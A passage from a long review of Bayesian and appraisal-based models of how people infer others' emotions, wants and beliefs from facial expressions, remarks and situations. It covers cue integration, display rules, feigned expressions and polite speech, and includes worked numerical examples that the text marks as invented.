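In the fourth experiment, 53 observers saw both of Grace's reactions, which had been enough to infer any combination in the plane scenario. This time, observers inferred the correct combination in all four congruent conditions, but in only one of the four incongruent ones. In two others they still preferred the belief that made her action reasonable, and in the last they couldn't decide between the combinations. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.950.

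| What observers saw | Agent caused the outcome? | Inferring wants | Inferring beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reaction | No | Successful | Mostly unsuccessful |
| Two reactions | No | Successful, with one exception in the version with unblended faces | Successful |
| One reaction | Yes | Successful | Successful only if the belief made sense of the action |
| Two reactions | Yes | Mostly successful | Mostly successful only if the belief made sense of the action |

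Knowing what Grace did therefore made observers better at inferring some combinations of want and belief and worse at others. Wu and colleagues explain this with the principle of rational action, which inverse planning also assumes. This assumption lets observers learn a lot from a single face because it rules out most alternatives, but it misleads them about people who act against their own wishes, such as those under threat or struggling with an addiction.

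People rarely give a friend something they believe is poison, so the observers were not irrational to need strong evidence that someone had. Their answers count as wrong only because the experimenters had decided what Grace wanted and believed before choosing her facial expression.

### Testing simpler explanations

Wu and colleagues compared their model with two reduced versions, one without Grace's reactions and one without her action. The table gives each version's correlation with observers' answers.

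| Experiment | Full model | Without reactions | Without the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, one reaction | 0.954 | 0.147 | Same as full model |
| Plane, two reactions | 0.953 | 0.114 | Same as full model |
| Plane, unblended faces | 0.950 | 0.085 | Same as full model |
| Powder, one reaction | 0.985 | 0.528 | 0.843 |
| Powder, two reactions | 0.950 | 0.379 | 0.893 |

The version without reactions was bound to fail in the plane scenario, where it had only the prior. It did better in the powder scenario, but it couldn't distinguish a would-be murderer from someone adding sugar to a friend's drink, because both take the same action. The version without the action was significantly worse than the full model when observers saw one reaction, but not when they saw two.

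The third alternative was a regression with no theory of mind. It learned to predict observers' answers directly from the outcome, whether Grace had acted, and features of her face such as happiness or surprise. The researchers trained it on 33 of the 44 conditions and tested it on the other 11, repeating this 10,000 times with different splits. Its median correlation with observers' answers in the test conditions was 0.583, compared with 0.957 for the full model. But 33 examples is very little to learn from, and a system trained on thousands of situations might do much better.

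The full model's correlations are high partly because its inputs include people's own judgements of how likely each face would be in each situation. The model applies Bayes' rule to these judgements to infer the situation from the face. The experiments therefore show that the situations people infer from faces are consistent with the faces they expect in those situations, even where both seem odd, as with surprise. They don't explain why people expect particular faces in particular situations, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. One way to explain this is with a model that computes appraisals, as the Split or Steal model does.

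The observers also had an easier task than they would in real life, because they chose from two wants and two beliefs that the researchers had listed. If someone looks upset at the news that a colleague has survived a plane crash, an observer has to think of possible reasons without a list, and may never think of the right one.

### Reverse appraisal in the prisoner's dilemma

Psychologists who study reverse appraisal examine the same inferences, but focus less on how probable each explanation is than on what people conclude about a person between seeing her expression and deciding what she wants. Shlomo Hareli and Ursula Hess, whose work Ong and colleagues cite in their review, showed in 2010 that people use emotional reactions to judge character. Observers thought that someone who reacted to blame with anger was more aggressive and self-confident, but less warm, than someone who reacted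 with sadness. The observers' beliefs about how the person had appraised the situation helped to explain these judgements.

De Melo and colleagues developed the idea in 2014 in five experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a computer-animated partner's face reacted to the result of a round. A player mainly wants to know whether the partner intends to cooperate. The partner's decisions give some evidence, and its expressions can help explain them. If the partner smiles after defecting while the participant cooperated, it is probably pleased to have taken advantage. If it looks regretful instead, it seems to blame itself for a bad result and may cooperate next time.

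The first experiment showed that the same expression can have opposite effects. Participants responded more negatively to a smile from a competitive partner than from a cooperative one, so the smile did not simply make them like the partner more. We can reproduce this result with Bayes' rule and made-up numbers. Suppose a participant thinks the partner is equally likely to want to cooperate or to win at the participant's expense.

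| When the partner smiles | Likelihood if it wants to cooperate | Likelihood if it wants to win | Posterior that it wants to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both cooperate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| After it defects and the participant cooperates | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

For simplicity, the table ignores what the decisions themselves reveal about the partner.

The second experiment compared facial expressions with written statements of the matching appraisals, such as whether the partner liked the result and whom it blamed. The statements had the same effect as the faces on participants' decisions to cooperate. This suggests that the appraisals a face conveys are enough to produce its effect on cooperation, and that participants weren't merely reacting to a pleasant or unpleasant face.

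The remaining experiments examined whether people infer a partner's appraisals when they use its expressions to predict its behavior. De Melo and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. The results supported the idea that expressions changed what participants expected the partner to do by changing what they thought about its appraisals. Such an analysis can mislead if participants first decide that a partner is hostile and then describe its appraisals to match. The researchers therefore also varied the appraisals directly, which makes that explanation less likely.

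This work and the Bayesian models are mostly compatible, but they differ in what they put between an expression and a conclusion about the agent's mind. De Melo and colleagues put appraisals there. The model of the *Golden Balls* clips uses emotions, because it compares what people see in a player's face with what they think she would feel. Wu and colleagues put nothing there, and their model goes straight from a face to beliefs and desires using people's ratings. Ong and colleagues' version includes the emotion and adds up over all the possibilities:

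P(b, d | x, o) ∝ Σ P(x | e) × P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

The sum runs over emotions e, and x is the expression. If people infer appraisals directly from faces, a modeller could replace e with the agent's appraisals. The two models might give almost the same answers about wants and beliefs, so a close match with observers' answers wouldn't show which is right. The mediation experiments provide evidence about this intermediate step, which the Bayesian studies don't test directly.

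The Bayesian models add a way to weigh an expression against everything else the observer knows. Reverse appraisal explains why a regretful look after a defection suggests that the partner wants to cooperate, but not how much a participant should trust that look if the partner has already defected five times. After those defections, a Bayesian observer would have a low prior that the partner wants to cooperate, and would change his mind only if regret were much more likely from a cooperative partner than from a competitive one. Comparing those likelihoods also matters because the partner in the prisoner's dilemma could gain from misleading participants, whereas Grace had no reason to fake an expression.

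## Combining a face or a remark with the situation

An observer often knows what happened to someone and can also see her reaction. If a friend misses her bus and looks upset, the event and her expression fit together. If she smiles instead, the observer has to decide how much weight to give each. Ong and colleagues list this inference as cue integration, where a cue is anything observable that bears on the emotion, such as an event, a face, a posture or a remark.

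Psychologists long treated the face and the situation as competing cues to emotion. Paul Ekman and colleagues held that facial expressions signal emotions in much the same way everywhere, which suggests that observers should rely mainly on the face. In experiments that supported this view, people who saw posed expressions without any context usually named the intended emotion. But these experiments can't show how observers judge an emotion when the situation suggests a different one.

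In 1996, Carroll and Russell gave observers a written description of a situation along with a face, and the observers often relied on the description to judge the person's emotion. In 2012, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov showed observers people's reactions to winning and losing in sport. The observers couldn't tell from the faces alone whether something good or bad had happened, but they could tell from the bodies.

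Neither side's results settle which cue matters more in general. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) object in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* that many of these experiments paired clear but contradictory cues, such as a fearful face with a situation that would make most people angry. Observers may have ignored one cue because they concluded it was wrong, which they might not do when the cues are compatible.

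### Multiplying the cues

Ong and colleagues propose that observers use both cues and give more weight to whichever is more informative. Their formula follows from the causal graph, in which the outcome causes the emotion and the emotion causes the expression. With e for the emotion, o for the outcome and x for the expression, the derivation takes three lines:

1. P(e | o, x) = P(x | e) × P(e | o) × P(o) / P(o, x)
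2. P(x | e) = P(e | x) × P(x) / P(e)
3. P(e | o, x) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | x) / P(e)

Line 1 comes from the graph, and line 2 is Bayes' rule. Line 3 substitutes line 2 into line 1 and drops the terms that don't depend on the emotion. The resulting formula requires only observers' judgements of the emotion from each cue alone, and P(e), how common they think the emotion is. Both single-cue judgements already include P(e), so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by P(e) corrects for that.

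Line 1 uses P(x | e) instead of the general P(x | e, o) because the graph has no arrow from the outcome to the expression. The formula therefore assumes that the expression is independent of the outcome given the emotion.

### Why clear cues count for more

The formula has no explicit weights. A cue counts for more if it restricts the possible emotions to a narrow range, which is what cue reliability means here. Ong and colleagues measure it with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

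H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values of the emotion, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero if only one value is possible and highest if all are equally likely, so a reliable cue has low entropy.

Ong and colleagues illustrate this with someone opening a parcel from home, which usually brings some joy. The table adds invented figures to their example, with three levels of happiness that are equally likely beforehand.

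| What the observer sees | Low | Medium | High | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Clear frown only | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous face only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| Parcel and clear frown | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Parcel and ambiguous face | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.53 |

With the clear frown, the observer concludes that she is unhappy despite the parcel, but the ambiguous face hardly changes what he would have concluded from the parcel alone. The same formula can therefore produce face dominance or context dominance, depending on the cues. If researchers could choose the reliabilities to fit the results, the formula would be too flexible to test, so they need to measure each cue's reliability separately first.

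### Wheels and faces

Ong and colleagues did this in their third wheel-of-fortune experiment, with 465 people recruited online. Observers saw only where the wheel stopped on about a third of the trials, only the character's face on another third, and both on the rest. They rated the same eight emotions as before.

The researchers made 18 faces with software. Twelve varied in how pleasant and how intense they looked, through changes to the lips, eyes and eyebrows. The other six mixed emotions, such as sadness, surprise and happiness. The researchers paired faces with prizes at random, so a character might grin after winning the smallest prize on the wheel.

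The model estimated the two single-cue distributions from the trials with one cue, then predicted the ratings on the trials with both. The table shows how well its predictions and those of two simpler models correlated with the observers' ratings.

| Model | All pairings | Unhappy face, largest prize | Happy face, smallest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 0.812 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| Face only | 0.733 | 0.343 | 0.678 |
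| Outcome only | 0.692 | 0.465 | 0.297 |

If faces conveyed emotions fully, the prize should have added nothing, but the combined model was clearly better than the face alone.

When the face and the outcome conflicted, observers seemed to follow whichever was positive. The face predicted their ratings better when the character looked happy about a small prize, and the outcome predicted them better when the character looked unhappy about a large one. Only the difference for happy faces was statistically significant.

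Ong and colleagues' model reproduced this pattern without a built-in preference for positive cues, because the positive cues were more reliable. The average entropy was 1.60 bits for happy faces and 2.66 for unhappy ones, about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely ratings and among six, respectively. Large prizes had lower entropy than small ones (1.99 against 2.39 bits).

The list of emotions may explain part of this difference. Five of the eight are negative, and nearly everyone would rate all five low for a smiling character, but a scowling character could be angry, disgusted or disappointed. Ong and colleagues warn against treating "positive cues win" as a general rule, since the reliability of cues may differ in other settings.

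Their measure also combines each observer's uncertainty with disagreement between observers. The researchers pooled ratings from different people, so a face can have high entropy even when every observer is confident, if they disagree with each other. Only an observer's own uncertainty should affect how much that observer relies on the face.

### Wheels and remarks

In the fourth experiment, 150 people saw the same gambles with a remark instead of a face. The ten remarks included "awesome", "yay", "meh", "yikes" and "dang". The combined model's correlation with the ratings was 0.733, compared with 0.570 for the remark alone and 0.668 for the outcome alone. Its average error was not significantly smaller than with the outcome alone. When the remark and the outcome conflicted, the combined model was hardly better than the outcome alone by either measure.

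When a character won the largest prize and made a negative remark, the predictions of the model that used only the remark had a slightly negative correlation with observers' ratings (−0.147). For example, observers who saw only the remark "Dang" rated the character's happiness at 2.66 out of 9. Observers who saw only the wheel for one of the outcomes rated the character's happiness at 8.18, and those who saw both the wheel and the remark gave an average rating of 8.75.

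According to the formula, a remark that suggests unhappiness should lower the estimate. But someone who says "dang" after a big win is probably impressed, not upset. Ong and colleagues suggest that observers took such remarks as sarcasm or exaggeration, though not all observers did, and not for every pairing. Each pairing received only about five ratings, so the increase from 8.18 to 8.75 could be due to chance. Chance less easily explains why "dang" didn't lower the rating at all.

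This is a failure of the independence assumption, because what "dang" signals depends on what has just happened. Without the assumption, the formula is:

P(e | o, x) ∝ P(x | e, o) × P(e | o)

The observer now has to consider how likely a happy person is to say "dang" after winning a large prize, not how likely happy people are to say it in general. Judgements of the remark on its own are not enough to estimate that probability.

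### Photographs, stories and films

The same problem arises with faces if people express an emotion differently in different situations. Goel and colleagues point out that someone angry with her boss will probably look different from someone angry with a driver who cut her off. They suggest adding an arrow from the situation to the expression, but they tested the original formula, which lacks that arrow, on richer material than wheels and computer-generated faces.

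The stimuli were 604 photographs of professional actors, each paired with the short scenario the actor was performing. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Le Mau and colleagues had already collected ratings of 13 emotions from about 2,500 people, who saw a photograph, a scenario or both. The prior came from another 44 people, who rated how likely they were to see each emotion in daily life.

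Adding the face to the scenario made predictions slightly worse. Estimates from the scenario alone had a correlation of 0.865 with the ratings of people who saw both, compared with 0.840 for the combined model and 0.660 for the face alone. The face may have hurt predictions because the photographs mostly repeated information already in the scenarios, so the formula counted the same evidence twice and produced overconfident estimates. The comparison also depends on how researchers turn ratings into probabilities. When Goel and colleagues used ratings of certainty instead of intensity, the combined model and the scenario alone did about equally well.

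The combined model did better than the scenario alone for amusement and happiness, about equally well for anger, contempt, disgust, sadness and surprise, and worse for awe, embarrassment, fear, interest, pride and shame. Goel and colleagues note that people report seeing happy expressions most often in daily life and fearful ones least often, so they may know better what a happy face means.

Across three further studies, a model using the scenario alone best described 59% to 77% of participants, the combined model 20% to 30%, and a model using the face alone 4% to 18%. Participants who relied more on the scenario scored somewhat higher on a test of which emotions situations usually cause. Reliance on the scenario was moderately stable over two weeks, and reliance on the face was less stable.

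Observers can see from a written scenario which parts of a situation matter, and the scenario doesn't change as they read. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (Ortega, Murai and Whitney, 2025) describes a study in which 944 students viewed silent clips from films, documentaries and home videos, or single frames from them. The students rated how positive and how intense a character's feelings were. Some saw the whole scene, some saw it with the character blurred out, and some saw only the character.

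Ortega and colleagues also compared the Bayesian formula with a plain average of the two cues. Earlier tests lacked this comparison, so a model could do better than its rivals just by using both cues, even if observers didn't weigh them by reliability. If the judgements from each cue form a bell curve and all ratings are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average, with each cue weighted by one divided by its variance. Suppose judgements from the face average −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and judgements from the scene average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The face gets four times the weight, so the Bayesian estimate is −0.28, while the plain average is −0.1.

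| Correlation with ratings of the whole scene | Single frames | Videos | Videos, each observer separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian formula | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.596 |
| Plain average | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.589 |
| Character only | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.548 |
| Scene only | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.478 |

The plain average predicted group ratings better, but the Bayesian formula did better in the last column, where the researchers predicted each person's ratings of the whole scene from that person's own ratings of the separate cues. The formula's advantage there is statistically significant but tiny, at 0.007. Ortega and colleagues conclude that individuals weigh cues by how ambiguous they are, although some simply average them. However, they estimated ambiguity from how much observers disagreed, so they didn't measure how unsure each person was.

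The evidence that observers combine cues in these scenes is much stronger. A model that used only the less ambiguous cue at each moment did worse than both models that combined the cues. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for actors, because "character only" included posture and movement as well as the face, and a silent scene without its main character may explain less than a written story.

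### How reliably faces signal emotions

All of these studies take the face term, P(e | x), from observers' ratings, which is the right source for a model of observers. A system for inferring what someone feels instead needs data on how often people who make that face actually have the emotion.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that this connection is loose. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same facial movements can accompany several emotions, or none. The photographs of actors fit this conclusion, since Goel and colleagues report that the actors scowled in only about 30% of the angry scenarios, similar to the rate in daily life. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis in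 which Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the standard expressions are only weakly related to people's emotions.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy disagreed in a published comment on the meta-analysis, arguing that emotions do reliably occur together with the predicted expressions. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million online videos, and reported in 2021 that 16 types of facial expression occur in similar contexts around the world. Their study didn't measure what the people in the videos felt, though.

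The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since an expression can accompany an emotion well above chance and still be weak evidence of it. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry and 10% of the time when they aren't. (The second figure is invented.) If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is angry, seeing her scowl raises it only to 25%. If he knows that someone has just reversed into her car, and already puts the chance at 70%, a scowl raises it to 88%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 64%. His conclusion depends more on the situation than on her face.

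The face term should therefore usually be broader than one based on clear, computer-generated expressions, even before allowing for people who hide what they feel. It should also depend on the observer. Ong and colleagues note in their review that people from different cultures interpret the same faces differently. East Asian observers, for example, tend to look at the eyes for longer than Western observers.

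The "dang" and angry colleague examples suggest that the face term should also depend on the situation, but that would need much more data. Researchers would have to collect natural expressions of each emotion in many situations, such as anger at a boss, a driver and a child. Goel and colleagues say that testing their extra arrow will require building such a collection.

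## When people hide, feign or adjust what they show

What a person shows also depends on who is watching. Bowlers who make a strike tend to smile when they turn round to their friends, not while they are still looking at the pins. Crivelli and Fridlund's *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* describes this finding and others like it. Only about 20% of judo fighters who won a medal match showed the smile that happiness is supposed to produce, and fighters smiled when interacting with the audience, whether or not they had won a medal. In another study, participants left a laboratory and found a bright green furnished room where there had been a bare corridor. Those with friends looked more surprised than those who were alone or with strangers, but they didn't report feeling more surprised.

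An expression is partly an action, because it can affect whoever sees it in ways the agent wants. Someone who understands this can hide a feeling, exaggerate it or show one she doesn't have.

### Display rules

A display rule is a social norm about which emotions to show, hide or feign, and in front of whom. Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the term in 1969 to explain why expressions they considered universal still differ between cultures. They believed that every culture teaches its members when to alter their expressions. In their best-known experiment, Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films. The two groups' faces were similar when the students watched alone, but with an experimenter in the room, the Japanese students covered their distaste with smiles more often than the Americans.

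Display rules also vary within a culture. *Are you really smiling?*, a study of emojis, explains that they depend on who shows which emotion, to whom and in what setting. For example, people tend to find anger more acceptable from a man than from a woman.

Matsumoto (1990), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, asked Americans and Japanese how appropriate it was to show various emotions in different social situations. He expected the answers to depend on how much a culture puts the group before the individual and accepts differences in power, and on whether the onlookers belong to the person's own group. A textbook account, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules*, gives a stark summary in which Americans may show fear, anger and disgust in company, while Japanese people show them only when alone.

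Later evidence suggests the difference is more one of degree. *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008) reports a survey of more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Respondents everywhere endorsed some regulation of their emotions, and more openness with their own group than with outsiders. Individualistic and collectivistic cultures differed in how much expression people endorsed overall, and in which emotions people thought suitable for each audience. These surveys measure what people consider appropriate, so they are weaker evidence about what people's faces do.

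### Faces as social signals

Fridlund rejects the assumption behind display rules, that culture covers up a true expression. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, he explains that he took his alternative from research on animal signals. On this view, a face indicates what the person is likely to do next and influences what the other person does. A smile is an invitation to be friendly, a scowl is pressure to give way, and a pout is a request for help. A blank face gives the other person nothing to respond to, and is not a suppressed emotion.

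This view fits the bowlers well. It also makes sense of some differences between cultures in how people read faces, which display rules don't explain. People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea treat the gasping face, which Western psychologists usually label as fear, as a threat. Crivelli and Fridlund support this with matching tests, observations of behaviour, and carvings of threatening witches that date back more than a century. Someone there who reads the face as fear will infer that the other person is about to back down, when he may be about to attack.

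Crivelli and Fridlund complain that researchers bring in display rules only when a prediction fails, so any result can be made to fit. Their own view has a similar weakness. They say that people who make faces when alone are imagining an audience, but an imagined audience is as easy to invoke after the fact as a display rule. There is some evidence for their explanation, since people who watch something alone make different faces if they believe someone elsewhere is watching it too.

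Someone modelling observers can leave this dispute open, since both sides agree that the audience matters.

### Adding the audience to the model

The simplest models assume that people show exactly what they feel. *Modeling Causal Inference from Emotional Displays* (Teo, Ang and Ong, 2022) makes this assumption in studying how people learn from others' reactions. Participants watched an animated figure press a blue switch, which did nothing, and then an orange switch, after which a bulb lit up. If the figure looked frustrated after pressing the blue switch, participants were more likely to think that it had expected that switch to work, and that the orange switch alone had lit the bulb. The model's predictions correlated with participants' ratings at 0.883. The assumption is reasonable here because the figure is alone, but someone with an audience, such as a salesman demonstrating the machine,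 might hide their frustration.

To allow for this, let a stand for the audience, g for the agent's aims towards that audience, and r for the probability that she regulates her expression in front of them. The probability of an expression x is then:

P(x | e, a) = (1 − r) × P(x | e) + r × Σ P(x | e, a, g) × P(g | a)

The first term covers expressions that follow directly from the emotion. The second covers expressions the agent chooses, summed over her possible aims, such as sparing someone's feelings or getting a better price. A modeller can use the softmax rule for this choice, as for any other action. The observer then has to infer both what the agent feels and whether she is regulating what she shows.

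If the guest who asked for tea and then noticed a pot of coffee always shows what she feels, dismay raises the probability that she prefers coffee from 30% to 77%, and a calm face lowers it to 9%.

Now suppose she is polite and hides her dismay half the time. A coffee lover, who feels dismayed with probability 0.8, then looks dismayed with probability 0.4 and calm with probability 0.6. A tea lover, who feels dismayed with probability 0.1, looks calm with probability 0.95. After a calm face, the probability that she prefers coffee is (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 0.21. Visible dismay is still just as strong evidence that she prefers coffee, because masking halves its probability for both kinds of guest and leaves the ratio unchanged.

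She might also feign dismay, perhaps to tease her host for keeping quiet about the coffee. In the third row of the table, she is assumed to do this 10% of the time when she isn't dismayed.

| What the guest does | Probability she prefers coffee if she looks dismayed | If she looks calm |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows what she feels | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Hides dismay half the time | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Hides dismay half the time and sometimes feigns it | 0.56 | 0.22 |
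| Always hides dismay | She never does | 0.30 |

Even rare feigning makes a dismayed look much weaker evidence. Most guests prefer tea and most of them are not dismayed, so far more guests could feign dismay than actually feel it. If the guest always hides her dismay, the host learns nothing from her calm face and keeps his original estimate of 30%.

The host can also work out how likely a calm-looking guest is to be hiding dismay. In the second row, a guest feels dismay 31% of the time and hides it half of those times, so 15.5% of all guests are hiding dismay. Since 84.5% of guests look calm, about 18% of calm-looking guests are hiding dismay.

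These results assume that both kinds of guest hide their dismay equally often. But a tea lover who is dismayed for some other reason, say because she has just remembered an unpaid bill, may have no reason to hide it from her host. If only coffee lovers mask, visible dismay raises the probability only to 0.63. The host's estimate of r also matters, and he may get it wrong if his guest comes from a different culture. If guests say what they think in his culture but not in hers, he will put the probability at 0.09 when he sees her calm face, though 0.21 or even 0.30 would be right.

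### Agents who expect to be read

A guest who hides her dismay is thinking about what her host will conclude from her face. An observer who knows this can reason about her reasoning. In *Integrating emotional expressions with utterances in pragmatic inference*, Wu, Tessler and colleagues modeled this by extending earlier work on polite speech.

Researchers recruited 120 Americans and excluded five who failed attention checks. Participants read stories in which someone tasted food that another person had made, said that it tasted good or bad, and looked happy or disgusted. Half the participants rated the food from one to six stars. The others judged how likely it was that the taster was trying to give accurate feedback, and how likely that the taster was trying to be nice. Both the words and the face affected the star ratings, but only the words clearly affected judgements of whether the taster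 was trying to be nice.

The model has three layers. At the bottom is a naive listener, who takes every face as a sincere reaction. Above that is the taster, who chooses a face x with that listener in mind, given how good the food really is (s):

P(x | s, w) ∝ exp(β × [w₁ × ln P_naive(s | x) + w₂ × expected stars given x])

The weight w₁ is how much the taster wants the listener to learn the truth, and w₂ is how much the taster wants the listener to feel good. The observer, at the top level of the model, uses Bayes' rule to infer the stars and both weights from the taster's words and face. The observer also thinks there is a 50% chance that the taster made the face involuntarily.

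Wu, Tessler and colleagues compared seven versions that made different assumptions about faces. The full version, just described, did best, with correlations of 0.78 for the food, 0.77 for the aim of being accurate and 0.88 for the aim of being nice. A version in which all faces are automatic scored 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79, so the advantage is small by this measure. But the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable one model makes the data than another, was about a hundred million to one in favour of the full version. A version in which tasters choose every face only to please had a correlation of only 0.39 for the food.

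So observers seem to believe that a facial expression can be either a reaction or a message, which is roughly a mixture of Ekman's view and Fridlund's, at least for food and two posed expressions. Disgust at food may be unusually hard to hide, as the researchers point out, so observers might be quicker to doubt other expressions.

#### Where the recursion stops helping

An invented example shows how allowing for feigned smiles changes what an observer should infer from a smile but not from a frown. Suppose a cake is equally likely to be good or bad, and sincere tasters smile at 90% of good cakes and 10% of bad ones. A naive observer, who assumes every taster is sincere, sees a smile and infers a 90% chance that the cake is good. Tasters who want to please the baker know this, so they smile at every cake. An observer who thinks half of all tasters do this should expect smiles for 95% of good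 cakes and 55% of bad ones. A smile then means a 63% chance that the cake is good, while a frown still means a 90% chance that it is bad.

A taster who knows that people discount smiles might praise the cake at length to show that she means it. But a polite taster can do the same, so the observer has to discount praise as well. Once every taster would react the same way to good and bad cake, the reaction is equally likely whether the cake is good or bad, and the observer is back at 50%, however many more layers of reasoning are added. Taking a second slice would still be informative if polite tasters couldn't bear to eat a second slice of bad cake.

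The observer also cannot tell from the face how many layers of this reasoning the agent has gone through. A taster who thinks the baker ignores smiles may not fake one, so if she did smile, it would be informative again. Wu, Tessler and colleagues model only one round of this reasoning, as the Split or Steal model does with its imagined viewers.

Crivelli and Fridlund suggest a simpler strategy, in which people keep something like a running average of how reliable a particular person's signals have been and trust new ones accordingly. For example, a baker who has noticed that a friend praises every cake but never finishes a slice can discount the praise without working out what the friend thinks the baker thinks.

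### What a mask reveals about its audience

If people adjust their faces to suit an audience, a false expression is evidence of what the audience wants. In *What do you really think?*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested whether children can make this inference.

In one of their stories, the Tigers beat the Lions at basketball. Tom is a fan of one of the teams, and his old friend Bryan plays for one of them, but the children don't know which. After the game Tom looks sad in front of Bryan and happy behind his back. His happiness in private suggests that he supports the Tigers. If Bryan played for the Tigers, Tom would have no reason to hide his pleasure, so Bryan probably plays for the Lions. The children never see Bryan's reaction, so their only evidence about his team is the sadness Tom feigned in front of him.

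Their first experiment tested 32 children aged seven to ten. The nine- and ten-year-olds identified both teams more often than chance, while the seven- and eight-year-olds performed at chance. In the second, another 32 children saw Tom's private face before his public one, so they didn't have to reinterpret the false one. The seven- and eight-year-olds now succeeded on both questions, but the five- and six-year-olds did not. *Understanding Social Display Rules* (Wu and Schulz, 2019) reports the fuller set of five experiments, with 211 children aged 7.0 to 10.9. Even the seven-year-olds could infer what both people wanted.

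Wu and Schulz argue that the task requires children to reason about what one person thinks another wants. But children could also solve it by assuming that the face someone shows you matches your wishes and the face they make behind your back matches their own. That rule would fail if Tom wanted to taunt Bryan, because Tom's public face would be the opposite of what Bryan hoped to see. A version of the story with a spiteful Tom would therefore test whether children take his aims into account. The task was also easy because it had only two teams and two expressions, and all the pictures were laid out side by side.

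### Anger and regret in negotiation

Tom has little to gain from misleading Bryan, but people in a negotiation can earn money by showing the right emotion. Many experiments have found that negotiators concede more to an opponent who seems angry, presumably because they infer that he has reached his limit.

Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that participants in these studies could not walk away without a deal. People who can't leave may give way to an angry opponent even if they would rather stop dealing with them. The studies may therefore overstate how well anger works outside the laboratory, where negotiations often break down.

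Faking anger can also backfire. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013) reports that people made higher demands of an opponent who faked anger, which the researchers attribute to a loss of trust. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes one of the experiments, in which participants set a price for a car after watching a video of a potential buyer. They asked for the lowest price when the buyer was really angry, a higher price when he was neutral, and the highest when he was faking anger.

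A model that only discounted suspicious displays would predict the same price for the buyer who faked anger as for the neutral buyer. The higher price suggests that sellers treated the faking itself as evidence about the buyer, for instance that he was trying to manipulate them and could pay more. This effect depends on sellers noticing the faking, and viewers did find the faking buyer less authentic. A more convincing display would presumably have the same effect as real anger.

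Regret is even easier to fake, because showing it takes so little effort. In de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a partner who looked regretful after defecting seemed likely to cooperate next time. Suppose, with invented figures, that partners who want to cooperate look regretful after 60% of defections and partners who want to win do so after 10%. If both kinds of partner are equally common, there is an 86% chance that a partner who looks regretful wants to cooperate. If competitive partners also fake regret half the time when they don't feel it, they look regretful after 55% of defections, and the chance falls to 52%. The participant would then learn more from the partner's next move.

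### Signs that a display is regulated

The best-supported sign of regulation is that a person's expression changes with the audience. The bowlers and the green room are examples. *Putting the Social in Emotions* cites another, a study in which adults smiled more in company than alone without reporting stronger feelings. *Children’s Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* describes preschoolers who smiled more at a disappointing present when the experimenter was there than when they were alone.

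Even when people are alone, though, their expressions don't always match their feelings. The same paper describes a study in which third- and fifth-graders smiled more than first-graders at a disappointing present even when they were alone, apparently to manage their own feelings. So when someone's expression changes with her audience, we can tell that she is adjusting it, but not always which version is closer to what she feels.

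There is much less evidence for timing as a cue. It seems plausible that a quick reaction is more likely to be genuine than one that comes a second later. Wu, Tessler and colleagues suggest testing whether observers assume this, since their own participants saw only still photographs. Psychologists also disagree about what brief flickers of expression reveal, if they reveal anything. Some believe the flickers leak emotions a person is trying to hide, while Crivelli and Fridlund interpret them as a conflict between two of the person's goals.

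A third clue is a conflict between a person's expression and their choices. If a guest beams at the tea she is served but makes coffee whenever she gets her own drink, the coffee is better evidence of what she likes. Choices are often harder to fake because the person has to live with the result. This argument rests more on logic than on experiments that use such conflicts to detect emotion regulation. People also choose with an audience in mind, which is why the Split or Steal model needed reputation terms, so a private choice is better evidence than a public one.

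Anyone who infers what people value from their reactions may mistake politeness or fear for contentment. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee hates the late shift. He assumes that someone who hates it would look unhappy in 80% of their meetings about it, and someone who doesn't would look unhappy in 10%. After three meetings in which she looks calm, he puts the chance that she hates it at about 1%. But if she is afraid of losing her job and would have looked calm whatever she felt, he should still put it at 50%. More calm meetings would only make him more certain, and he will most misjudge the people with the most reason to hide what they want.

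## Judging whether such a model is right

The manager who thinks his employee doesn't mind the late shift could check by asking her colleagues, asking her in confidence, or offering her a day shift and seeing whether she takes it. Someone who builds a model of emotion attribution can likewise compare the model's inferences with other observers' judgements, with what the agent reports feeling, or with what the agent does next. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

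Most of the experiments described so far compare a model's predictions only with observers' judgements. That is the right test for a theory of how observers think, and often the only possible one, since characters such as the stick figures at the wheel have no feelings. Contestants on the real *Golden Balls* could have reported theirs, but none of the experiments compared observers' judgements with the contestants' own reports.

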